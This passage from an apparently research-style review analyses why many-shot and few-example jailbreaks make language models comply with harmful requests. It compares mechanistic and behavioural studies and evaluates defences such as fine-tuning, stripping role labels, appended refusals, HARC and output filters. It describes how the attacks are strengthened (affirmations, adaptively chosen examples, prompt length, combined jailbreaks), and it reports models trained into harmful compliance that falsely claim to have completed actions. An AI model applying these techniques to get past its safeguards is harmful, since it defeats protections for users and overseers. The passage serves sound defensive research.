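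Categories of harm also overlap, which is why *PsychoSafe* (2026) merged the categories of 16 safety benchmarks. The varied examples in Anthropic's test came from every category except deception, but the sample answer published for illegal goods and services includes forging documents. The varied prompts may therefore have contained a fair amount of deception under other names, while prompts about discrimination probably contained less. If so, the varied examples were also closer to the final request, and the experiment can't show whether that closeness or their variety mattered.

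Researchers can remove much of this overlap. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, compared pairs of categories after excluding prompts that belonged to both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. They were studying the weights that models use to write harmful answers. They scored each weight W by

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

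where L is the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer and ∂L/∂W is how fast L changes with the weight. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. They then set the most negative weights to zero, except for those that ordinary tasks also needed.

Orgad and colleagues greatly reduced harmful answers in three open models by removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights. Removing weights identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The altered models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks. The researchers conclude that different kinds of harmful answer rely partly on the same components, but they don't claim that these components alone can produce such answers.

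Different kinds of refusal seem to share components too. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, help with crime, and requests that are too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. But adding any of them made models refuse more requests, including harmless ones, in much the same way. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

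If all refusals depend on a shared mechanism, examples about fraud might weaken it and make the model comply with requests about weapons, without the model inferring anything about the assistant or the setting. But then examples of any one harm should unlock others, and Anthropic's discrimination examples didn't unlock deception. The examples may instead act at an earlier stage, where the model still represents different harms separately.

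Narrow training spreads to other kinds of harm much more readily than that narrow prompt did. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) trained two small models with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers to requests from a single category. The models then scored about 4.6 out of 5 for harmfulness across all the categories tested, and only slightly higher in the category used for training. Training on privacy violations was the main exception. Training keeps changing a model's weights until harmful answers become likely, and the easiest way to make them likely may be to weaken the model's tendency to refuse on every topic. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so its effect may depend more on what its examples cover.

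The same study shows why transfer alone doesn't show whether a model has changed its judgment of what is harmful. Kabir and Tiganj also trained models on a mixture of harmful requests, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers. Both methods produced almost complete compliance, but the models trained with reinforcement learning still rated the requests as serious policy violations, while the fine-tuned models rated them as far less serious.

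A second test in the study only partly supports this contrast. Kabir and Tiganj told the models to reflect on safety standards before answering. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 for the model trained with reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 for the fine-tuned model, as one would expect if only the first had kept its judgment of harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores fell to 2.7 with reinforcement learning and 2.5 with fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model responded at least as strongly. Kabir and Tiganj describe fine-tuned models as unresponsive to reflection, which doesn't fit their Llama result.

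Pattern continuation also predicts transfer, but some versions of it fit the evidence better than others. Dai and Patel gave all the example answers the same opening phrase and checked whether models adopted it. Llama-3.1-8B used the phrase in 86.9% of its refusals when the phrase was neutral and in 51.5% when it was agreeable, so copying the surface form of the examples is not enough to produce compliance. Gemma-4-31B used the agreeable phrase in about half of its compliant answers but in almost none of its refusals. A more abstract version, in which the pattern is that requests get answers, is consistent with these results, but its predictions about topic are almost the same as those of general compliance.

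When Anthropic relabeled or swapped the speakers in a set of insulting exchanges, the power law's starting height changed, but the model still learned from each example at nearly the same rate. However, every version still looked like a conversation with an empty space for the next answer, so the model still had a cue to continue.

### Harmless questions are a different outcome

Broad misalignment makes ordinary answers worse instead of removing a refusal, so it is a different kind of transfer, not a stronger degree of general compliance. An assistant that complied with every request would help with a weapon and still give sensible advice about loneliness. The absence of broad misalignment in several of the models that Liu and colleagues tested therefore isn't evidence against the general account.

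Eliciting insults also took far fewer examples than eliciting harmful compliance. Anthropic gave Claude 2.0 examples in which an assistant insulted people who had asked harmless questions. After about eight of these, the model insulted the user more than half the time. For deception, it took about 128 matched examples before the model complied half the time. The comparison is rough because the researchers used different methods to detect insults and harmful compliance, but it suggests that examples change an assistant's tone far more easily than its refusals.

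Training experiments show more directly that a model can learn to misbehave on one subject without becoming equally bad on others. Orgad and colleagues looked for weights behind broad misalignment and removed them before fine-tuning a model on narrow bad behavior. The model still learned the narrow behavior but gave fewer misaligned answers outside that domain.

A third kind of request could help distinguish the accounts. Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, for example because they lack the necessary tools or the question makes no sense. Kabir and Tiganj found that their models trained with reinforcement learning claimed to have completed actions that weren't available to them and made up information about things that don't exist. We would expect this from models that were ready to comply with any request. Joad and colleagues found a narrower effect when they removed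 the safety refusal direction. Their models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

### An experiment that could separate the accounts

The test proposed earlier tracks the harm and refusal signals as examples accumulate before a fixed request. It would separate the accounts better if it also varied the topic of the examples. Each set of examples could come from the request's own category, one nearby category, one distant category, several nearby categories, or several distant ones. Anthropic's test changed variety and distance together, and comparing these sets would separate their effects.

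All the sets should have the same number of examples, the same total length and the same kind of answer, so that one topic isn't represented by essays and another by plans. Harmless exchanges and filler text of equal length would show how much of the effect comes from length. The researchers would also have to exclude examples that belong to more than one category, as Orgad and colleagues did.

At each prompt length, they would record compliance and both signals, recomputing the directions with the examples in the prompt. The refusal signal will probably be harder to measure. Husieva and Alvarez studied conversations that build up to a harmful request and found that directions taken just before the answer varied more between attacks and models than harm directions did. If the refusal signal appears unchanged, the measurement may simply have failed.

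If only the refusal signal falls, that would favor general compliance as the explanation. If the harm signal for the new topic weakens first, researchers could restore it to its original level. Refusals should then return if reassessment is the cause.

To test for pattern continuation, they could present the same examples as a record of someone else's answers and see whether compliance on the new topic falls sharply. They could also ask the model to do something it can't, such as send an email when it has no means of sending one. A model that has only reassessed harm shouldn't claim to have sent the email, but one that has become ready to comply with any request might.

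The calculation with three kinds of assistant suggests another test. Bigelow and colleagues treat examples as evidence and steering as a change to the priors. If narrow examples fail because the model assigns a higher prior to a specialist than to a general helper, then steering it slightly toward the general helper should make the same examples start to increase compliance with other harmful requests. The steering would have to be too weak to cause much compliance by itself. If narrow examples still didn't transfer, that would count against the explanation based on priors.

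## What few-example and strengthened attacks add

A handful of examples gives a model much less evidence about how the assistant in a prompt behaves than hundreds do. If a handful has the same effect, either each example matters more than the many-shot curves suggest, or something else in the prompt contributes.

Few-example attacks are older than the many-shot result. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) reported that a few demonstrations could be enough to jailbreak a model. Zheng and colleagues strengthened such attacks in 2024. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the improved version often succeeded even against defended models. Dai and Patel credit Ma and colleagues (2025) with improving many-shot attacks through affirmations, negative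 demonstrations and an adaptive choice of examples. Kim and colleagues combined examples with another kind of jailbreak, an instruction meant to weaken refusals.

### How a small change can replace many examples

The equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to persona questions shows how a modest change elsewhere could replace most of the examples. Without steering, the crossover point, at which the demonstrated behavior becomes more likely than not, is

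N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

where b is the starting log odds, γ the evidence the examples carry and α the discount on later examples. Take b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, numbers invented for illustration. Then N* = (6/1.5)² = 16. If some change to the prompt adds 3 to the log odds, b becomes −3 and N* falls to (3/1.5)² = 4.

With no examples in the prompt, the same change raises the probability of compliance only from about 0.2% to 4.7%. A developer who tested the altered prompt without examples would still see the model refuse about 95% of the time, even though it now takes only a quarter as many examples to reach the crossover.

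Bigelow and colleagues tested shifts of this kind only by steering, so treating a change in the prompt as such a shift is an interpretation. They found that for some traits models already lean toward, such as an interest in science or music, the learning curve rose more sharply or levelled off sooner. But steering had a roughly linear effect only over a limited range and tapered off beyond it, so even the shifts they tested directly didn't add up indefinitely.

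How many examples a shift saves also depends on the discount. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* derives a number of examples, k, that is sufficient if every example carries the same amount of evidence:

k ≥ (1/Δ)·(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

Here λ is the initial weight of harmful behavior in the model, Δ is the evidence per example, and ε is how close the model has to come to purely harmful behavior. With Δ = 1, λ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, ten examples are enough. Adding 3 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 20 and raises λ to about 0.02, so seven examples are enough. The saving is much smaller than in the first calculation because later examples count in full here, so fewer of them are needed to supply the same evidence.

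Shifting the starting odds, doubling the evidence in the examples, or removing the discount would each bring the crossover from 16 to 4. The table gives the probability of compliance in each case.

| Examples | Original | Higher starting odds (b = −3) | Stronger examples (γ = 3) | No discount (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 18% | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
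| 16 | 50% | 95% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |

An attack that needs four examples instead of sixteen is consistent with all three altered columns. To tell them apart, researchers would need the whole curve, especially the rate with no examples, which only a shift in the starting odds changes.

In the format experiment by Liu and colleagues, an instruction to continue raised the rate of misaligned replies from 3.9% to 52.3% with the same eight reckless answers in the prompt. That is a 27-fold increase in the odds, or 3.3 in log odds, close to the invented shift above. When the prompt contained safe advice, the same instruction produced no misaligned replies in 128 attempts. The instruction could work only by amplifying harmful examples, or it could raise the odds by the same factor after safe advice too. If the rate after safe advice was one in 10,000 without the instruction, a 27-fold increase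 would bring it to about 0.3%, and 128 replies would probably still include no misaligned ones.

Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, can change the effect of examples as well as the starting rate of safe answers. They added a few example exchanges to two kinds of system prompt and tested the combinations against six jailbreaks. When the system prompt described the model as a safe assistant, the examples raised the rate of safe answers by 2.0% on average and by up to 4.5%. When it described safe answering as a task, they lowered the rate by 6.6% on average and by up to 21.2%.

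The equation can't explain this reversal, because in it a given set of examples pushes in the same direction whatever the starting odds. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce a role but distract the model from a task. If so, the surrounding prompt partly determines what the model takes from the examples. But their experiment used other kinds of jailbreaks, so it doesn't show that the reversal also happens with examples of harmful compliance.

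### The number of examples and the length of the prompt

More examples usually make a longer prompt, so an apparent effect of the number of examples could be an effect of prompt length. When Kim and colleagues compared prompts of equal length that contained different numbers of examples, attack success depended mainly on length.

Dai and Patel's shortest prompts separate the two causes better. With only four examples in the prompt, compliance in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B still depended on how many were harmful. These examples came to at most 8,000 characters, a few pages of text, far too little to strain any of these models. This shows that a few examples have an effect of their own, but the effect may be small, because 2,808 test replies per condition were enough to detect small differences.

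*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of prompt length without any examples of compliance. The researchers gave harmful tasks to agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's started at about 80% and fell as the padding grew, although the paper gives its final rate as about 10% in one place and half the original rate in another. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

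So length alone can raise or lower refusal rates, but these results may not fully apply to many-shot prompts, because the padding came after the task, whereas a many-shot prompt ends with the request. When Hadeliya and colleagues put the padding first, performance declined more slowly. Fewer refusals also didn't mean more harmful tasks completed, because at 200,000 tokens Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless ones.

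Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) makes this plausible. Eliav asked models harmless questions about facts from a long description of an invented world, and refusals rose from 0% to between 79% and 90% near the models' context limits. A refusal at the end of a very long prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has recognized harm.

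Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, used real documents instead of padding. They put 1,543 risky requests to 16 models, with and without a related document averaging about 5,400 words. With the document, the rate of safe answers fell from 94.0% to 76.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 73.7% to 40.4% for GPT-4o and from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which required one safe answer without a document but two with it, one with the request placed before the document and one with it after. If the two answers were independent, that rule alone would lower Llama's 74.2% to about 55%, leaving most of its drop unexplained. The documents were also about the risky subject, so their content may have mattered as much as their length.

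Length could also affect harm recognition directly. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guardrails, which are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe. When neutral Wikipedia text surrounded an unsafe passage, the guardrails caught 76% of unsafe passages at a total length of about 250 words, but only 25% at about 32,000. When the researchers instead filled the same length with copies of the unsafe passage, the detection rate fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, as the unsafe passage became a smaller part of the text. In the six guardrails the researchers examined more closely, attention to the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.

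If assistants behave like these guardrails, a long prompt could weaken the harm signal without teaching the model anything about what is acceptable. Probe readings would resemble those from harm reassessment, but the cause would be different. This would also help explain why meaningless filler sometimes worked in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The explanation fits harmful examples less well, because a prompt full of them is more like the repeated passages than the diluted ones. The comparison between guardrails and assistants may not hold, though, because a guardrail classifies the whole text, while an assistant has to assess the final request.

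### When more examples have less effect

In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, Gemini became less misaligned as the number of examples grew. They varied the number of reckless financial answers from 2 to 64, and did the same with a set of false beliefs. The table shows what percentage of coherent replies to other questions were misaligned.

| Examples | Financial advice | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
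| 2 | 40.6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 39.7 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 39.7 | 14.3 |
| 16 | 27.4 | 17.2 |
| 32 | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| 48 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| 64 | 7.8 | 12.7 |

Two financial examples had about as much effect as eight and about five times as much as 64. The S-curve can't fit these results, because in its equation adding examples always raises the log odds. Gemini refused more often in the longer prompts, so it wasn't simply returning to ordinary answers.

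The obvious explanation is that many examples of reckless advice make it easier for the model to detect that something is wrong. That would count against harm reassessment, which predicts that repetition makes the advice look more routine. Prompt length is a less likely cause. The eight financial answers whose length Liu and colleagues report had about 34 words each. If the rest were similar, 64 answers came to little more than 2,000 words. Even with the questions added, that is far shorter than the prompts at which Eliav's models began to refuse harmless questions.

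Still, Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples at each size, and they caution that the decline could come from the particular examples they added or the length of the prompt, rather than the number of examples. The false beliefs show no comparable decline. Because the experiment measured broad misalignment, it doesn't show that compliance with harmful requests would peak at a few examples.

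The financial curve shows that two examples can be enough to change a model's behavior well beyond their topic. This fits pattern continuation best, since a clear pattern could prompt the model to continue it after very few examples. It also fits a character explanation if two pieces of reckless advice are enough for the model to infer a reckless adviser. Either explanation needs a second, opposing process to account for the later decline.

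### What a stronger attack can reveal

An attack that works with a few short examples weakens the case for prompt length as the cause, and for the idea that a model's standard of harm wears down gradually over hundreds of exchanges. It is still compatible with faster reassessment, which is one interpretation of the reversal after two examples in the "opposite day" experiment by Lampinen and colleagues.

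Affirmations could strengthen an attack under any of the three accounts. Praise for an earlier harmful answer might suggest that the assistant is obliging, that such answers are acceptable in this setting, or just that the next turn should look like the last. Higher compliance alone can't distinguish these accounts. If affirmations also raised compliance without any harmful examples, they would have to do more than reinforce the pattern set by those examples, but they could still be changing either the model's readiness to comply or how it interprets the request.

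An adaptive choice of examples is even less informative. The procedure keeps any examples that work, whatever the reason, so its success doesn't show why they work. It may also find examples that exploit a quirk of one model, and these would be a poor guide to how ordinary examples work. Researchers could learn more from the chosen examples than from the success rate, for instance by checking whether the examples cover more topics than a random selection or share a layout.

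When an attack combines examples with another jailbreak, the model's activations may mostly reflect the other jailbreak. Chua and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the harm or refusal signal without any examples. To isolate the effect of the examples, researchers would have to measure both signals in four conditions: the plain request, the request with the examples, the request with the other jailbreak, and the request with both. If the harm signal fell only when the other jailbreak was present, the combined attack would provide no evidence that examples make a model reassess harm, even if it needed only a few examples.

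## What successful defences reveal about the cause

If harmful examples work by changing one thing in a model, a defence against them should work if it protects that thing and fail otherwise. Testing a defence therefore also tests the three accounts, though imperfectly, because a defence can succeed without affecting whatever the examples changed.

### Defences that look alike

With the invented values used earlier (starting log odds b = −6, evidence γ = 1.5 and discount α = 0.5), the equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to persona questions gives a 50% probability of compliance after sixteen examples.

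Suppose three defences each cut the rate of harmful compliance to 1.8%. Extra safety training lowers b from −6 to −10. A change to the prompt weakens the effect of the examples, lowering γ to 0.5. A filter blocks 96.4% of the model's harmful answers without changing the model.

| Examples | No defence | Lower starting odds | Weaker examples | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.005% | 0.2% | 0.009% |
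| 16 | 50% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% | 3.6% |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 88% | 3.6% |

A researcher who tested prompts with only 16 examples couldn't tell these defences apart, although one fails almost completely by 64. The full curve shows which quantity a defence changed, but not why it changed. A lower γ could mean that the model infers less about the assistant's character, about what is acceptable, or about the pattern it should continue.

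Compliance may also require a model both to follow the pattern in the examples and to fail to refuse. If so, a defence that blocks either step will work, whichever step the examples affected.

### Safety training and the learning curve

Arora and colleagues used their Bayesian law to study what safety training changes. They took their small models, which had been trained on artificial text from five hidden sources, and trained them further to favor one source. They then tried to get the models to produce text like the other four again by putting examples in the prompt.

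Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning on text from only the favored source mostly changed the priors. Past a certain amount of training, the fitted prior shifted abruptly toward that source, and larger models needed more training to reach this point. The models could still produce the other sources' text.

Preference training (DPO) changed more of what the models knew about all five sources. It even made text from the favored source less likely, a known side effect of rewarding only the gap between better and worse continuations. But the law also fitted worst after DPO, with an average error of 0.085, compared with 0.070 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.028 after the original training. The other three laws deteriorated similarly, so the fitted numbers are least reliable where the estimated change is deepest.

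Arora and colleagues compared a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after instruction tuning. The tuned version had lower priors for harmful answers and for all three sets of unpleasant personality statements. But with enough examples, the fitted probability of the unsafe behavior still rose to its maximum. They suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computation, compared with the original training, to change a model's knowledge.

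Training that changes only the prior can't plausibly protect a model against a long prompt. With the earlier illustrative values (K = 0.1, P⁺ = 0.8 and P⁻ = 0.01), each example adds about 0.44 to the log odds of the compliant assistant. To keep the compliant assistant less likely than not after 256 examples, training would have to lower its prior to about 10⁻⁴⁹. A defence that still works at 256 examples has almost certainly changed what the model learns from them.

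In an early attempt at a defence, Anthropic fine-tuned a model to refuse prompts that looked like many-shot attacks. According to Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows to Jailbreak*, this only delayed the harmful answers. In terms of the power law, fine-tuning raised the curve's starting height but did not change its slope.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 attacks and ordinary conversations. Each attack had at least eight harmful or insulting exchanges and ended with a proper reply, and the training rewarded only that reply. Half the attacks used the model's real role labels, while the rest put a whole conversation inside one user message with made-up labels.

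This training flattened the slope. For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to +0.001. For one set of harmful requests that the model hadn't seen in training, it became clearly positive, so more examples made the harmful answer less likely. Two AI judges also rated the model's answers to prompts with 48 examples, or 28 in the third set. The table gives the average share of answers they considered appropriate.

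| Test set | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Original model, made-up role labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, source used in training | 55% | 98% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 71% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 78.5% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 98.5% | 36.5% |

The fine-tuned model could still learn from prompts. It did as well as the original on a task that required working out a rule from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests. So K can't have fallen to zero on every task. The training seems to have taught the model that a run of bad answers in a prompt doesn't indicate how it should answer next. This is a larger change than a lower prior, and it shows that Arora and colleagues' finding about ordinary instruction tuning doesn't hold for all training.

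The defence's success still doesn't favour one account of the cause. The model may have stopped treating the bad answers as evidence about its own character, as evidence about what is acceptable, or as a pattern to extend. The defence also may not hold as more examples are added. On the first set of harmful requests the slope stayed negative, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work again at around 256 examples, far more than fitted in the 8,192 tokens they used.

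Meta had already used a similar method in a released family of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning on safe replies that follow unsafe demonstrations, and reports that this effectively neutralized attacks with up to 256 examples, with little or no increase in false refusals. The final request in Meta's test was unrelated to the earlier exchanges, so the test resembles one with topic-mismatched shots, but the report doesn't specify whether "unrelated" meant a different category of harm.

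The claim is hard to reconcile with the results of outside researchers Ackerman and Panickssery, who found that Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model in the family, still gave inappropriate answers to 45% of the first set of requests above. Meta's published comparison was for the 405B model, so size may explain the difference. Alternatively, Meta's training may have stopped compliance from spreading to unrelated requests but done less about requests from the same source as the examples, which are the kind Ackerman and Panickssery used. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be easy to test on an open model.

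### Changing where the examples seem to come from

The last column of the table above also shows a defence. A company that hosts a model can strip real role labels from user input, which forces an attacker to invent substitutes. The original model, with no retraining, gave almost no inappropriate answers to harmful requests when the labels were made up.

This is good evidence for pattern continuation. It also helps show whether format changes the height of the learning curve or its slope, which eight-example experiments left open. In all three sets of harmful requests, the slope became significantly flatter, so the model learned less from each example. For insults, the slope didn't change, and the model still insulted users in most of its answers. Anthropic's earlier test, in which new speaker labels left the rate of learning nearly unchanged, also used insults.

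Ackerman and Panickssery offer a more mundane explanation for part of the benefit. An 8-billion-parameter model may be bad at reading unfamiliar labels and so fail to recognize the text as a conversation. They expect a stronger model to recognize it more easily. If they are right, removing the usual labels protects a model only while it is too weak to recognize the conversation without them.

They also tried to change how the model represented authorship directly, by adding directions for "user", "assistant" or text the model had written itself to its activations. The change was either too small to stop the attack or large enough to disrupt ordinary learning from the prompt too. This is slight evidence against the idea that authorship matters, though the directions may have captured authorship poorly.

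Liu and colleagues tested a defence that does not change the harmful text or its layout. They wrote user messages that contained reckless advice and told the model to continue in the same way, either directly or by invoking a false authority. They ran the same messages with and without a system prompt that marked the advice as untrusted evidence. This table shows the percentage of replies to unrelated questions that were broadly misaligned.

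| Instruction to continue | Advice | No system prompt | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Finance | 53.3 | 0 |
| Direct | Sports | 49.5 | 0 |
| False authority | Finance | 40.0 | 0 |
| False authority | Sports | 56.2 | 0 |

Each zero is 0 out of 105 replies. If the replies were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 3.5%, which would still be a very large improvement. The model could also use facts that appeared only in the untrusted block, so it wasn't just ignoring that block.

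The reckless advice did no measurable harm once the model had been told what kind of text it was. This result contradicts any account in which mere exposure to harmful text corrupts the model. But, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the system prompt both told the model where the text came from and, because it outranks a user's instructions, overrode the request to continue. If the override alone prevented the harm, the experiment shows only that a model obeys the more senior of two conflicting instructions, which is consistent with all three accounts.

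Separating the two effects would take one system prompt that only names the source of the text and another that only forbids imitating it. The experiment also didn't include attacks optimized against the defence or spread over several turns. It measured broad misalignment, so it is unknown whether the same system prompt would stop a model from answering a harmful request after hundreds of examples.

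Maginative reports that one of Anthropic's techniques, which classified and modified the prompt before the model read it, cut the success rate of a many-shot attack from 61% to 2%. Because the technique combined detection with a change to the text, it isn't clear what the model did differently.

### One refusal at the end of the prompt

Chen and colleagues built a defence on their explanation of why a request's representation drifts toward the harmless region as examples accumulate. They argue that reading N harmful examples has nearly the same effect as briefly fine-tuning the model on them. To a first approximation, the shift in the activation Z for a request x is

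ΔZ ≈ −(η/N)·Σ ∇Z(x)·∇Lᵢ

where Lᵢ is the training loss on example i, ∇ means the rate of change with respect to the model's weights, and η acts as a learning rate. A refusal in the prompt should then push the other way, and the two shifts should add.

One paper's defence appends a fixed exchange, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's real request. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the attack's success rate on one benchmark from 63.5% to 4.2%, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the 63.5% was measured with 32 or 64 examples. Two fine-tuning methods reduced the rate to 28.0% and 25.0%, and inserting ten safe examples into the prompt reduced it only to 55.0%. The defence barely affected scores on harmless tasks.

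The formula doesn't explain this success very well. It is a sum, so the order of the examples shouldn't matter, but the same refusal left the success rate at 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt and 42.5% when placed in the middle. The formula also divides by N, so the shift is an average over the examples. That average wouldn't grow as similar examples are added, so something else must explain the steady drift.

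Models like Llama process text from left to right, so later text can't alter the activations already computed for earlier words. A refusal placed after the request therefore can't move the request's representation back to the harmful region. It can only affect what the model computes afterward, as it prepares its answer. Chen and colleagues mainly measured attack success, so the defence could be working without reversing the drift.

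The effect of position is more useful evidence about the cause than the defence's success. Ming Liu's experiment with dogs and cats showed the same effect. Both results fit a model that continues the most recent pattern. The other two accounts treat the examples as evidence about the assistant or about the setting. The results count against any version of these accounts that ignores the order of the examples, because one refusal among dozens of compliant answers would then be the same evidence anywhere in the prompt. A version that gave recent examples much more weight could still explain the results.

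The defence also stopped two kinds of multi-turn attack that contain no series of worked examples, reducing their success rates to zero in all four models tested. A reminder to refuse, placed just before the answer, may help against almost any attack. Many-shot attacks on the two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked only about 10% of the time without any defence, so there was little room for improvement. Both models are now well behind the leading ones, whose developers may use different defences.

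### Strengthening the harm and refusal signals

Chua and colleagues designed a defence for models that register harm but fail to act on it, the failure at the center of the general compliance account. Their method, HARC, fine-tunes a model so that its harm and refusal signals are active together on harmful requests. For each harmful prompt, the training penalizes

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

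where p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the model's activations align with the harm and refusal directions, and m is the target. If m = 0.5, p_harm = 0.4 and p_ref = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, most of it for the weak refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the training penalizes either signal for being active at all. The same penalties apply while the model writes its answer, and further terms train it to refuse in words and to keep its ordinary behavior on harmless requests.

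HARC reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Both models also refused fewer harmless requests on a test of excessive caution. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data, without the penalties on the signals, reduced the attack success rates to 15.7% and 25.7%, respectively. The extra terms therefore helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coupling, because HARC also had the term that preserves ordinary behavior.

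None of the four attacks used demonstrations. They were PAIR (rewording) and CodeAttack (disguise), both discussed earlier, a persuasion-based method, and a scenario-based attack, DeepInception. The paper mentions many-shot prompts only in its survey of earlier work. HARC's results are therefore no evidence about why examples work, even though its rationale resembles the general compliance account.

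HARC's results against other attacks suggest how it could be used to test harm reassessment. HARC reduced PAIR's success rate on Llama from 47.0% to 6.0%, but reduced CodeAttack's only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Chua and colleagues explain that their training amplifies an existing signal. PAIR leaves at least one of the two signals active in the prompt, while CodeAttack leaves almost nothing to amplify. If HARC also failed against many-shot prompts, that would suggest that the examples had removed both signals, as harm reassessment predicts.

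Success would be harder to interpret because, despite the name, the penalty is a sum of two separate terms, each of which raises its own signal independently of the other. A model trained this way might resist harmful examples because it represents harm more strongly, because it refuses more readily, or because the two have become linked. Versions of HARC that acted only on the prompt, or only on the answer, reduced harmful answers about as much as the full method, so the results don't show which stage needed correcting.

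### Longer reasoning and outside filters

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers can let them do this for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini from attacks, without training the models against any of them. In one experiment, they gave the models arithmetic problems and told them to ignore a block of text in the prompt. The block contained many examples with wrong answers, such as the right answer plus one.

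More examples made the models more likely to copy the error. But for any given number of examples, the error rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer. When the wrong answer was seven times the right one, the attack failed with very little reasoning, worked with somewhat more, and failed again with more still. Zaremba and colleagues think the models first needed enough computation to follow this harder pattern. These results suggest that the examples do influence a model, but that it can overcome their influence if it reasons long enough to check its instructions.

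It is unclear whether the same holds for harmful requests. Many-shot attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on the researchers' misuse prompts and up to 25% of the time on reworded versions. Longer reasoning gave no clear benefit. If the examples only made a model careless about harm it could still recognize, more reasoning should have helped. But many of the reworded requests were ambiguous, and Zaremba and colleagues doubt that answering them always broke the rules. Unlike an arithmetic problem, a borderline request may have no right answer for the model to recover by reasoning.

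The benefit of reasoning also depends on whether attackers can see it. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning protected smaller open models against instructions hidden in outside text, but made them less robust when attackers could read the reasoning.

Filters avoid the question of what happens inside the model. Meta's Llama Guard 3 is a separate classifier that can screen requests, answers or both. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives its effect on the 405B model in English, relative to the same model without it:

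| What the filter screens | Change in unsafe answers | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | −76% | +95% |
| Answers | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

Screening answers removed about as many unsafe replies as screening requests, with a much smaller rise in false refusals. These figures come from general safety tests, not tests of many-shot attacks specifically. A filter on answers should work about equally well under any of the three accounts, because the danger of an answer doesn't depend on why the model wrote it. The filter is therefore a sensible defence for a developer who doesn't know why examples work, but its success doesn't help determine which account is right.

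A prompt filter can miss an attack if it checks for a feature the attack lacks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability lowered the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B only from 63.5% to 56.5%. The reduction was probably small because a many-shot prompt consists of fluent questions and answers with no unusual wording.
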